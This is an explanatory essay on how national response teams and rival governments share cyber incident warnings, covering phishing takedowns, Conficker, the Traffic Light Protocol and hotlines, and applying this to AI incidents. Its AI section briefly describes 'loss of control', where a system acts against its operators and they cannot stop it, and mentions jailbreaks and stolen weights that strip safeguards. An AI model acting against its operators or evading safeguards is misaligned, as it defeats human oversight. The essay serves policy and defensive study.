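# Sharing AI incident and misuse intelligence between rival states

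## What is a threat report, and who passes it on?

A computer emergency response team (CERT), which many teams prefer to call a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), receives reports of computer security incidents, helps contain them and warns others. A national team does this for a whole country. Because attackers work across borders, the teams share reports with one another, and since the early 1990s they have done so even between states that spy on each other. "Threat report" is a loose name for what they share, which can be anything from a single web address to a long account of a hacking group's habits. Governments and technology companies now have to decide whether warnings about artificial intelligence can be shared the same way, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of warning.

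### From a fake bank page to a takedown

Most threat reports passed on each day are about routine incidents. Phishing made up 57% of the 15,877 incidents that HKCERT, Hong Kong's response team, handled in 2025. In phishing, a criminal puts up a copy of a trusted website to collect passwords, often on a server in a different country from the victims.

In *違法・有害情報対策*, a talk on dealing with illegal and harmful content, Kamata (2007) described one such case day by day, without naming the month or the countries. Kamata managed the early-warning group at JPCERT/CC, Japan's national team. On the 12th, someone reported eleven fake Japanese-bank sites. Staff found that six were already offline and wrote the same day to the providers responsible for the other five, in four countries. Six more reports came in on the 13th. By then three of the seventeen sites were still up, and JPCERT/CC sent more notices,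 one of them to a fifth country. One site was still up on the 17th, so the team sent another notice. On the 18th all seventeen were down, and on the 19th the team told the person who had reported them.

The bank might have written to the providers itself, but a direct request does not always work. In another of Kamata's cases, a Japanese company asked an American provider to stop a fake site, and the site stayed up until the company turned to JPCERT/CC, which took the matter up with the provider. Kamata did not explain why the provider then acted, but listed language, culture and law as barriers that cooperation between teams helps to overcome. When a report takes the full route, the victim reports to its own national team, that team contacts its counterpart in the country where the server sits, and the counterpart asks the local provider or the owner of the machine to act.

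That last step is mostly persuasion. *Phishing* (Du, 2005) describes how it worked at China's national team, CNCERT/CC, which received 223 phishing reports in 2004 from more than 33 financial and security organisations around the world. Staff identified the location, owner and provider of the server hosting the page, and a local branch then tried to convince the owner to take the page down and hand over data. Du noted that "CERT is not police" and that the owner is usually a victim too, since criminals have broken into the machine.

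Some reports lead to a takedown faster than others. China Daily (2022), a state newspaper, carried an account of CNCERT/CC's successes, which were chosen for display. In one case from January 2020, the team found an email address sending phishing messages and contacted both the domain's registrar (the company that sold the name) and the national team in the registrar's country. The registrar suspended the domain the same day. JPCERT/CC (2020) gave a less flattering but more useful figure, because it is a rate across the team's notifications: 35% of phishing sites in 2019 were still active three days after the team had sent notice. Some administrators never answered. Some sites also showed their fake page only to visitors with Japanese addresses, or only between 9am and 6pm Japanese time, so a provider abroad who opened the link would have seen nothing wrong. A report therefore has to include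 enough evidence to convince a recipient who doesn't know the sender. Analysts at the Australian team AUSCERT (2025) still check by hand each suspect address that one client institution sends them, hundreds a week at busy times, before they ask anyone for a takedown.

According to CNCERT/CC's weekly bulletin, *网络安全信息与动态周报* (2025), the team handled 75 incidents in the week of 7 to 13 April 2025, 32 of them across borders, and worked with registrars and foreign teams on 26 complaints about counterfeit sites.

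### What the sender gives away

The phishing exchange works partly because the sender reveals so little. The message contains an address and a picture of a fake page, and any customer who got the fraudulent email could have supplied both. Other kinds of message reveal more.

An *incident* is an event that harms or threatens a computer system, whether or not an attacker caused it. The Hong Kong government's *Security Incident Handling for Companies* defines it as an adverse event that threatens, among other things, a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Chinese reporting rules in force since 1 November 2025 (in China Law Library's English translation) cover human actions, technical flaws and force majeure as well as attacks. Anyone who reports their own incident admits that something went wrong in their systems, and the details let the reader judge how well the sender can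 monitor its own networks.

An *indicator of compromise* is a technical trace of an attack, such as a network address or a file's fingerprint, that others can search for on their own machines. Indicators are the easiest thing to exchange in bulk. Zhao (2018) counted more than 22,000 items, including malicious addresses, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and vulnerabilities, on a platform for Asia-Pacific response teams between November 2012 and September 2016. The teams of both mainland China and Taiwan had accounts there. Some indicators are risky for the sender to share, though. If only someone with access to the attacker's server could know an address, sharing it reveals that access.

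*Threat intelligence* is a broader term for information about attackers, their tools and their methods that helps others detect or prevent attacks. A single item may be harmless to share, but a year of them shows the recipient which groups the sender watches and roughly how.

*Attribution*, the judgement of who carried out an attack or caused an incident, is the most sensitive part of a threat report. It is easy to get wrong because the server used in an attack may not belong to the attacker. In 2006, customers of Chase Manhattan Bank received emails that led them to a fake survey page. Netcraft, a British company that monitors websites, found the page on a server of China Construction Bank's Shanghai branch, and a fake eBay login page at the same address. The bank was state-owned, but intruders had hacked its server, according to SC Media's *Chase scam traced to Chinese bank*. The pages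 could be removed without identifying the intruders, and teams can contain many other incidents without settling blame. A sender who accuses someone is likely to be asked for evidence, which may come from a source the sender wants to protect. The accused may also be the recipient of the report.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, includes several of these distinctions in a checklist in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), a guide to voluntary sharing. The checklist covers whether the information came from a "privileged or non-public source" and whether the sender got it directly or through someone else. A separate part covers the attacker's identity, with a confidence level of unverified, speculative or confirmed.

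### Flaws, numbers and labels

A *flaw*, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a product that an attacker could exploit. A flaw is a *zero-day* if the maker has not yet fixed it, whether or not the maker knows about it. Sharing a zero-day with a rival is awkward because the rival can use it against anyone who runs the product until a fix arrives, and the sender loses the chance to do the same. Officials use the term *intelligence equities* for a government's interest in keeping a flaw, source or method secret because its own agencies use it.

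Security researchers handle such cases through a routine called *coordinated disclosure*. The finder confirms that the flaw is real, writes it up so that somebody else can reproduce it, and tells the maker privately. If the maker does not answer, or if many companies build the faulty component into their products, the finder can ask a coordinator, often a national response team, to reach them all. The maker reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a fix. Finder and maker agree on a publication date, and finders commonly set a deadline so that a slow maker cannot keep the flaw secret indefinitely. On the agreed date, the maker releases the fix and one or both publish the details. Attackers can then study the fix to work out the flaw and target users who have not installed it.

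Parties that share reports of software flaws need to know that they are talking about the same flaw. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that gives each flaw one number, made up of a year and a serial number. The Heartbleed flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. MITRE, an American non-profit corporation, created the list and has run it with US government money. It also authorises software makers and others to assign numbers. A maker can reserve a number before it publishes anything, so the people working on the repair can refer to the flaw without giving its details. The nearest thing to a common naming system for software flaws is therefore run by an American institution, while China has its own database, the CNVD, run by CNCERT/CC.

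The *Traffic Light Protocol* deals with a different worry, how far a recipient may pass a message on. Organisations classify their documents in incompatible ways, as Kopriva (2022), in *TLP 2.0 is here*, pointed out, and a common marking saves them from negotiating each time. According to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*, Britain's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre devised the protocol in 1999. The work of standardising it passed in 2015 to FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which is the worldwide membership body of response teams. In the current version, which FIRST (2022) made authoritative from August of that year, the sender chooses among four labels:

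- TLP:RED keeps the message with the individual people who receive it.
- TLP:AMBER lets them tell those in their organisation, and among its clients, who need to know. A stricter variant leaves out the clients.
- TLP:GREEN opens it to their professional community, though not to the public.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

A recipient who wants to share a message more widely than its marking allows has to ask the sender. The only enforcement is the recipient's wish to keep getting messages. That is usually enough among colleagues, but it may not be when the recipient's government wants to read a message marked red.

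### The same distinctions for AI

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes or nearly causes serious harm. Different kinds of incident would produce very different reports.

*Misuse*, a person's or group's deliberate use of an AI system for a harmful purpose, is closest to the phishing case. Suppose a fraudster has a chatbot write the fake bank page. The company that runs the chatbot can check the account, requests and network addresses and pass on indicators much as a response team would, though this reveals how closely it watches its users. The company can do this only while it runs the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and run it privately, and its developer then can't see or stop what they do with it.

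When an AI system malfunctions, there is no attacker to block. In the extreme case, loss of control, the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. A useful warning would have to explain what the system did, under what conditions, and what eventually stopped it. Nearly all of that would also reveal how capable the sender's models are and how well the sender controls them.

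Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can run the model without the safeguards its developer maintains. A foreign state is an obvious suspect in such a theft, so the government that ought to be warned may be the one the victim suspects.

A threat report can also cover ordinary software flaws that an AI system finds. In two weeks of January 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them of high severity (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic was working with Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which fixed the flaws in a release the following month. Coordinated disclosure worked well enough here, but it relies on human maintainers. It is unclear how it will cope when findings arrive at that rate for many products at once, and some finders don't want to tell the maker. Anthropic also said that finding the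 flaws cost less than building working attacks on them, which favours defenders for now.

Existing forms suit some of these cases better than others. CISA's checklist covers the model's name, version and architecture, the hostile prompt and the model's response, which suits an attack on an AI system. The agency excludes risks to human life, health, property and the environment from the playbook's scope and refers organisations to their existing procedures for those. The checklist would have no obvious place for a loss of control that involved no intruder.

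The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) tries to clarify what the various channels are for by separating three activities that people tend to treat as one. The Forum is the developers' trade body, and its members were then Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The last row of the table applies the three activities to the fake bank page.

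| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, ahead of trouble | After a defined event, within a set time | At once, while the event unfolds |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the event |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Fake bank page | Teams exchange lists of malicious addresses | The bank notifies its regulator | The provider removes the page |

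Keeping sharing separate from mandatory reporting is useful because a company will tell its peers less about worrying findings if doing so triggers a legal duty to report. Requiring reports also doesn't give a government people who can act on them. The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at the US standards agency NIST in May 2026 that it stays out of mandatory reporting. Its members instead share information under an agreement they signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models (such as jailbreaks, which get a model past its safeguards), threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes.

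It is hard for outsiders to judge how much information passes through this arrangement. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found the details of its implementation and use unclear. Six months later, the Forum wrote that sharing had brought concrete improvements at member firms, but its brief does not describe any. All the members are American companies or parts of them, so the agreement has not been tested between rival states.

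A warning between governments doesn't fit neatly into any of the Forum's categories. An *incident notification* is a time-sensitive message to another government about a particular event. Like incident reporting, it is prompted by an event, but no law requires it and the recipient has no authority over the sender. Diplomats classify such steps as *confidence-building measures*, which are voluntary acts, such as exchanging contact lists, that lower the risk of one state misreading another.

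Two rivalries matter most for whether such notifications can work. The more important is between the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build most of the strongest AI models, and because their governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The second is between Russia and the West. They have fewer dealings over AI, but their response teams also cooperated until sanctions and war removed some teams from the network, so theirs is the better-documented case of an exchange breaking down.

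## How have response teams in rival states helped each other?

Response teams began to exchange warnings because of the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. Written by a student at Cornell University, it disabled large parts of the internet in November 1988. According to FIRST's own history, the reaction was isolated and uncoordinated, with people repeating one another's work and circulating conflicting fixes. Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the first response team, which became known as CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. APRICOT's *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center*, a set of slides from a 1997 conference, describes the team's intended role as a focal point for internet users' security concerns.

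The US Department of Energy soon had its own team, and others followed, each with its own funding and users. They found it hard to work together across languages, time zones and technical conventions. After a second worm in October 1989 exposed the problem again, the teams founded FIRST in 1990. Its members were American at first, and the first European members joined in 1992, according to BCS, the British professional body for computing. Some of these teams were close to the state. According to a 1994 FIRST press kit, the US standards agency NIST ran the secretariat, and the members included a US Air Force team sponsored by the Air Force Cryptologic Support Center.

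*Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of incident response from 1989 to 2005, describes a tight-knit community that struggled to keep up with the growing number of attacks but could not easily trust newcomers. China's CNCERT/CC was one of those newcomers when it joined in the early 2000s. Russian teams also joined.

Teams in Asia formed a regional group, the Asia Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team (APCERT), at about the same time. Its members include China's CNCERT/CC, Japan's JPCERT/CC, South Korea's KrCERT/CC and Taiwan's TWCERT/CC. Because the members are teams rather than states, Taiwan's team can deal with CNCERT/CC as a fellow member. Taiwan has no place in the directory of government cyber contacts that UN members have since set up, because Beijing claims the island and keeps it out of the United Nations. APCERT holds a yearly conference and a yearly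 drill in which the teams work through an invented attack. The Chinese, Japanese and South Korean teams also have a separate three-way arrangement and meet each year.

### Blocking Conficker

The best-documented case of rivals helping each other against a live attack is the response to Conficker, a worm that spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows from November 2008. Microsoft had released a fix four weeks earlier, but many computer owners had not installed it. On 20 November about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing the sensors of SRI International, an American research institute. By nine the next morning the rate had reached 115,000 an hour.

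The infected computers formed a botnet that could receive instructions over the internet. Defenders had learned to block botnets that got their instructions from a few fixed addresses, so Conficker's author had every copy of the worm generate the same new list of 250 internet addresses each day and try to reach them. The author could generate the list too, and needed to register only one address on it to give the whole botnet new instructions. Researchers soon worked out the algorithm, so they could register the addresses first and point them at "sinkholes", servers that recorded every infected machine that contacted them.

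For a while this depended on one small company, Support Intelligence, which was registering 500 names a day largely at its own expense. Piscitello (2010), who worked on security at ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, described in *Conficker Summary and Review* how the effort outgrew that arrangement. On 28 January 2009 Support Intelligence asked ICANN for financial relief. Six days later ICANN staff, the FBI, Microsoft and several domain registries met in Atlanta. A registry keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com, so it can block a name without anyone having to buy it. The registries for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz agreed to block the names, and ICANN waived its fees.

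The second version of the Conficker worm also used .cn, China's national domain. The Washington Post's *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* (2009) pointed out that a sovereign government, not ICANN, had authority over .cn. ICANN staff helped the researchers contact CNNIC, the .cn registry, which has close ties to the Chinese government.

The account of what happened next comes mainly from *Conficker Working Group* (2011), the nearest thing to the responders' own review. The Rendon Group, a contractor, wrote it for the US Department of Homeland Security from interviews with 15 participants, and core members of the working group commented on the draft and helped write the recommendations. The participants had worried about getting China's cooperation, but it was easier than they expected. The Chinese authorities answered quickly once a public holiday was over and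 agreed to block the domain names. Some analysts told the interviewers that China even took over domain names that already had owners, without checking them first, which registries in most countries could not have done without an outcry. None of the 15 represented a Chinese organisation, so the report does not give China's own reasons for agreeing.

The group chose the Georgia Institute of Technology as a neutral place to store its sinkhole data, but China kept its own sinkhole's data. Attempts to share data between the two countries caused conflict in the group. China's reluctance is understandable because sharing a sinkhole log, unlike blocking an address, reveals which organisations have infected and therefore badly maintained computers. The Rendon Group noted that criminals could use such a log to find targets, and so could a foreign intelligence agency.

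The worm's author was watching the defenders, and made each new version harder to block:

| Version | Appeared | Addresses generated per day | Domain endings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | 250 | 5 |
| B | December 2008 | 250 | 8, including .cn |
| C | February 2009 | 50,000, starting on 1 April | at least 110 |

Version C left the group less than three weeks to coordinate with more than 100 countries. ICANN had never tried to reach all the national registries in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. The great majority of registries cooperated, but some would not block names without a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The blocking held on 1 April, and nothing happened.

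The success was only partial. The author had also given version C a way to pass instructions directly between infected machines, and a week later used it to install software for sending spam and selling fake antivirus programs. By the time of the review, no further instructions had followed and nobody had publicly identified the author. Earlier, in March, human error had let two or three addresses through, and more machines upgraded to version C. Most of those interviewed still thought the group had kept the author from using the botnet for a serious attack. Several called the cleanup of infected machines a failure, because at least five million were still infected a year after the worm appeared.

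The review's lessons were mostly about organisation. It advised future groups to agree early on rules for using shared data, to plan for a long effort, and to hire two or three staff so that the work did not rest entirely on volunteers. It also described a problem of trust relevant to sharing with rivals. The core members had known one another for years, but by late March the mailing list had at least 300 people on it, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. Yet a group that shares information only with people it trusts cannot reach every infected network. As one member put it, "At some point you have to give information to those you don't trust."

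Several participants thought the US government should support such groups but not lead them, because its leadership would politicise work with other countries. Piscitello wanted more formal channels, with agreed contacts and schedules, but warned against replacing the voluntary ones, because some people could not join a formal body for political or legal reasons.

### Agreeing about spam

Not long after the Conficker emergency, Chinese and American experts began a slower project on junk email, which had a diplomatic purpose from the start. The EastWest Institute, a policy organisation in New York, and the Internet Society of China, an industry body, convened the experts more than a year before Presidents Obama and Hu promised in January 2011 to cooperate on cybersecurity. This was "Track 2" diplomacy, in which people without official authority talk and keep their governments informed. The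 project's two leaders briefed officials in Washington and Beijing as the work went on.

*Fighting Spam to Build Trust* (Rauscher and Zhou, 2011) describes a joint US-Chinese project that included people from response teams in both countries. Its leaders were Karl Rauscher, chief technology officer of the EastWest Institute, and Zhou Yonglin, who ran the operations department of CNCERT/CC, China's national response team, and also held a post at the Internet Society of China. The American participants included Greg Shannon from the CERT at Carnegie Mellon and engineers from companies such as Google and AT&T, while the Chinese participants included staff from Tencent, Sina and China Telecom. More than thirty experts took part in about 50 meetings, some in person and some online.

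They chose spam because it was a large problem, then about 90% of all email, and their interests overlapped on it. They defined it as an electronic message that the recipient did not invite and that the sender distributes widely and in high volume. The definition leaves out the message's content, which probably helped them avoid an argument about censorship.

The experts recommended that network operators and email providers in both countries, and elsewhere, set up a forum for regular cooperation and voluntarily adopt 46 practices on which the two sides had agreed. One practice is for providers to use "feedback loops" across borders, which tell a provider when another provider's customers have marked its messages as spam. Another is for governments and industry to consider voluntary agreements for shutting down sources of spam in each other's countries. All 46 practices were already in use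 somewhere, which showed that they were feasible.

The report also recorded the Chinese experts' complaint that some American anti-spam organisations were biased against Chinese network addresses and did not explain their decisions to operators in China. The Americans were surprised that their counterparts wanted industry, not the government, to lead on many measures. The EastWest Institute's announcement, *Fighting Spam to Build Trust* (2011), presented the exercise as a first step towards harder subjects.

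In 2013 Rauscher told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that both recommendations were in effect, and that an international industry group, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, had made them part of its permanent work. Rauscher was a co-author assessing his own project, and providers can adopt a practice without much reducing spam. He credited the result to a trusted third party. He argued that governments suspect one another's security motives and are wary of companies' commercial ones, so an independent organisation can sometimes make more progress than either.

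Spam was also an easy subject to cooperate on. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, mentioned the agreement among several proposals to cooperate against profit-driven crime, but argued that such crime was not the main American complaint. James Lewis, who had led semi-official talks with Chinese security officials, told the same House hearing that the complaint was about commercial espionage, and that the United States accepted that all big countries spy.

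Rauscher and Zhou then spent two years on a harder subject, hacking. EastWest Institute's *Harmful Hacking and Other Cyber Challenges* (2013) announced this second project that November. Their report, *Frank Communication and Sensible Cooperation to Stem Harmful Hacking*, argued that talks between governments alone would be slow and subject to political influence. The case for involving experts is reasonable, but it is weaker for hacking than for spam, because some of the hackers work for the governments concerned.

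### Why it worked

Conficker's author and the spammers appeared to be criminals whom neither government had a reason to protect, though some analysts suspected a state behind Conficker. The responders didn't need to settle who wrote the worm, because blocking an address works the same way regardless. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to an arrest, but members of the working group hardly discussed the reward and regarded catching the author as a job for the police. CNNIC could therefore join without endorsing an accusation against anybody.

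Sharing the information also carried little risk. A list of the addresses that Conficker would try on 1 April was useless a day later. The list came from the worm itself, which anyone could capture, so sharing it exposed no secret source. China kept its sinkhole logs, which would have stayed useful for longer and revealed more about China.

Blocking the worm's domain names took registries little effort and protected users in their own countries as well as abroad, since the worm had infected machines almost everywhere. Support weakened when the work increased. Some national registries later said they would stop blocking version C, and some operators complained about the time they had spent on it. Dominioni and Hinkel (2025), in *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, described national response teams making a similar calculation. Some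 share information only in exchange for something else, and some answer a request for help only when the incident is spreading to their own users.

The requests were easier to send and to believe when people knew each other. One participant in the Conficker group estimated that 80 to 90% of its members would also be on the lists of earlier efforts. Morgus, Skierka and colleagues (2015), in *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response*, found that teams traditionally cooperate through small meetings, phone calls and chats with people they already trust. This trust is fragile because it belongs to individuals, and Dominioni and Hinkel listed staff turnover among the things that damage it.

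Tanczer, Brass and Carr (2018), in *CSIRTs and Global Cybersecurity*, treated response teams as a case of science diplomacy, in which technical experts support relations between countries. They contrasted the teams' everyday success in solving problems together across borders with the slow progress of states. Carr said at a workshop, reported in Digital Watch's *International cooperation between CERTS*, that scientists can sometimes lead cooperation that politicians cannot.

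That fits the spam project fairly well, and Conficker only in part. The Conficker researchers knew whom to ask and what to ask for, but the Chinese authorities made the decision on .cn, and they made it quickly because they wanted it. The experts in the spam project also had their governments' approval. In both cases experts made cooperation easy when the governments did not object, so neither case shows what experts can do against their governments' wishes.

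### Teams under security agencies

Many national teams have since moved closer to the parts of government that spy, police or censor. CNCERT/CC is now under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and controls its content. Russia's national team, the National Coordination Centre for Computer Incidents, belongs to the FSB, the domestic security service. A foreign team that reports an incident to either has to assume that officials who don't work on incident response may read the report.

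In 2015 Morgus and colleagues recommended that a national response team should stay out of censorship and should not be part of an intelligence or law enforcement agency or report directly to one. The FSB's control of the Russian team breaches this advice more clearly than the Cyberspace Administration's oversight of the Chinese team, because the Cyberspace Administration is not an intelligence agency and the objection to it concerns content control. Carr said at the workshop that close cooperation with intelligence agencies could make a response team less effective.

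Western teams do not meet this standard either. Britain merged its national team into the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The Australian Cyber Security Centre belongs to the equivalent Australian agency. Even the university-based CERT/CC came under suspicion in November 2015, when reports suggested that it had helped the FBI identify users of Tor, an anonymous browsing network. Morgus and colleagues noted speculation that CERT/CC might lose its reputation as an honest broker. Most of their interviews were with American and European experts, so the worry they recorded was partly about Western governments.

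It is hard to say how much harm it does to place a response team inside an intelligence agency. Some teams had close links to the military and to intelligence from the start, as the Air Force team in FIRST shows, and the network still grew. One argument for the placement is that an intelligence agency has skilled staff and sees attacks that others miss. The drawback is that the recipient of a warning cannot tell which part of the agency sent it or what the agency held back. Dominioni and Hinkel, whose interviews included the Russian team, named two causes of distrust. One is excessive "securitization", where a team refuses to cooperate with its foreign counterparts on grounds of national security. The other is politicisation, where a state avoids working with countries whose foreign policy differs from its own. They do not report how often either happens.

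### The UN norm

Governments have agreed in principle to keep response teams out of their conflicts. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under norm 13(k), a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that harms the information systems of another state's authorised response teams, or use its own teams "to engage in malicious international activity".

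The norm protecting response teams resembles the protection of medics in war. GPPi and New America's *CSIRT Basics for Policy-Makers* (2015), a companion paper to the study by Morgus and colleagues, reported that people compare response teams to fire brigades and emergency medical crews. The comparison helps explain why rivals could accept the norm, since each has a team to protect and none gives up a weapon it would readily admit to using.

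It is unclear whether states have kept the norm against harming the systems of authorised response teams. No UN body monitors compliance, and the norm's wording makes violations hard to judge. Morgus and colleagues asked whether any response team could count as "authorised" or only national ones, whether a state could simply declare a team authorised, and whether breaking into a team's systems without damaging them would count as harm. Unauthorised access is the most likely kind of violation, because a team's files contain reports of unfixed flaws and the names of victims, which a foreign intelligence service would want. A service that quietly copied the files could claim that it had harmed nothing.

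The second half, on not using response teams for attacks, is even harder to check from outside. When a response team belongs to an intelligence agency, the same organisation may defend one network and attack another. If the agency says its response team took no part in an attack, nobody else can confirm it. Morgus and colleagues wanted governments to publish a clear mandate for each national team, so that other states could at least see what the team was supposed to do.

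### The ties in 2025 and 2026

Routine contacts continue in Asia, as CNCERT/CC's cross-border caseload in April 2025 showed. APCERT's drill on 29 July 2025 was titled "When Ransomware Meets Generative AI" (TWCERT/CC, 2025), so the teams were already training for AI misuse. The next drill, on 26 August 2026, covered attackers who take over the software companies use to manage computers remotely (TWCERT/CC, 2026). Because the attacks are invented, participants can discuss them without revealing their own incidents. Drills also help staff learn whom to call, and not knowing this was one of the weak points in the Conficker response.

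Ties with Russian teams are weaker. FIRST suspended its Russian members in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. The Russian national team still took part in Dominioni and Hinkel's research in the summer of 2025, so it remained willing to talk to a UN institute about cooperation, but this is not evidence that Western teams were exchanging reports with it.

APCERT's members met in Australia in November 2025. The programme for the 26th (APCERT, 2025) lists opening remarks by the head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of an intelligence agency, and then a South Korean talk on running AI services securely. Denise Tsai of TWCERT/CC spoke next, about how advanced hacking groups deliver attacks through cloud services. Ming Liu of CNCERT/CC then surveyed large language models for code security.

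Less than six weeks after Chinese and Taiwanese response teams spent a morning at the same conference, Taiwan's National Security Bureau published its count of Chinese cyberattacks for the year. It reported an average of 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against the island's critical infrastructure, 6% more than the year before (Taipei Times, 2026). The bureau is an intelligence agency of one side in the dispute, and Beijing rejects such accusations.

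## Do hotlines between rival governments get used?

Response teams can ask one another to take down a fake bank page, but they can't ask whether a foreign military was behind an attack on a power grid. Rival governments have created separate channels for questions like that. The best-known model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a telegraph messenger to carry its cables. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the ambassador recalling that he prayed the messenger wouldn't stop to chat on the way.

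Leaders did use the hotline. VOA's *Kremlin*, a fact-check by the US government's foreign broadcaster, lists its use during the 1971 India-Pakistan war, the 1973 Yom Kippur war and the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It is harder to say whether the messages helped. Ruhl pointed out that most of them are classified and that nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline. The public record probably also overrepresents failures, since governments have a reason to complain when they get no answer and often have a reason to keep quiet when a call goes well.

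### Washington and Moscow

In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin extended the idea of a hotline to cyberattacks. The White House fact sheet *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three channels, each with different staff and triggers.

- The national response teams would continuously exchange technical data on malware that appeared to come from each other's territory.
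- Either government could send a formal inquiry about a serious cyber incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Washington and Moscow had linked these two offices in 1987, one in the State Department and the other now in the Russian defence ministry, and staffed them round the clock.
- In a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council could talk on a secure voice line.

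A joint working group on the subject first met that November. Washington suspended the group's parent commission the following spring, after Russia annexed Crimea.

The nuclear centres' link carried its first cyber message on 31 October 2016, more than three years after the agreement and eight days before the US election. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry into Russian interference in that election, the Obama administration gave Moscow at least five direct warnings. Before the message over the link, the head of the CIA had raised the matter with the head of the FSB in August, and Obama had confronted Putin in person on 5 September. On 7 October, the day Washington publicly blamed Russia, the national security adviser, Susan Rice, had handed the Russian ambassador a written message.

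In October 2016, the United States used its cyber hotline with Russia to send an email warning against interference in the US presidential election. According to NBC Philadelphia, part of it read, "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." The Senate Intelligence Committee counted eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, and found only three substantive. The United States followed up with technical details. Russia denied any connection and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity.

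Russian officials describe the same exchange differently. Oleg Khramov, a deputy secretary of the Security Council, told the newspaper Kommersant that the first request was vague and repeated media reports, while a second, in early 2017, gave specific network addresses. The Moscow Times (2017) reported his claim that Russia sent "exhaustive answers, including a technical plan", and that Washington did not follow up. Nikolai Murashov, a deputy head of Russia's national response team, also dated the first request to 31 October. According to Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US*, he offered to publish the correspondence if Washington agreed. The Senate committee's published text omits much of the American side, so outsiders can't tell how complete the Russian answers were.

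The channel carried a message and a reply, but by then there was little misunderstanding for it to clear up. The Americans had already accused Russia in public, and they regarded Obama's conversation with Putin as the real warning. Rice told the committee that using the link was meant to answer Moscow's frequent objection that Washington was not using official channels, and that she did not see it as an escalation. Another senior official, quoted by Lawfare, saw the choice differently: "the fact that we used this channel was part of the messaging." If using a channel is itself a threat, governments will hesitate to use it for an honest question. Rice thought the warnings as a whole had some deterrent effect, because Russia could have done more and didn't, but she said nobody could be sure.

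No public account describes a call on the voice line in 2016. US and Russian security staffs worked together more closely in 2021, when they set up a joint group on cybercrime. Khramov claimed that this cooperation eliminated REvil, a gang that extorted money by locking victims' computers, according to TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia's Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*. He said in TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity* that the two sides had also exchanged lists of critical infrastructure. In March 2022, the month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the White House left the group and, by Khramov's account, closed the channel. In December 2025 he said cooperation could resume if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025).

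The link between the nuclear centres stayed in use through all this. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired an experimental ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024) reported that Moscow had warned Washington over the link 30 minutes earlier, and a US official confirmed it. In TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*, the Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia had no duty to give notice, because the missile was not an intercontinental one, and that the warning went out automatically. Even while the United States was arming Ukraine, Russia sent a message that made the launch less likely to be mistaken for a nuclear attack. Sending it required no decision about whether relations were good enough, and no reply from Washington.

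### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed the record of both lines in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They want a new channel, so they have a reason to stress the old ones' faults, but the main cases are not in dispute.

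In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, killing three people. The US government called the bombing a mistake. Calls on the hotline went unanswered, and President Clinton did not speak to President Jiang for about a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter off Hainan island, and the fighter's pilot died. Calls again went unanswered. China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days, until the US ambassador delivered a letter of regret.

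China saw itself as the injured party both times. Taking the call quickly would have meant hearing the American explanation before Beijing had decided what it wanted in return. The ambassador's letter suited Beijing better because the two sides could negotiate every word.

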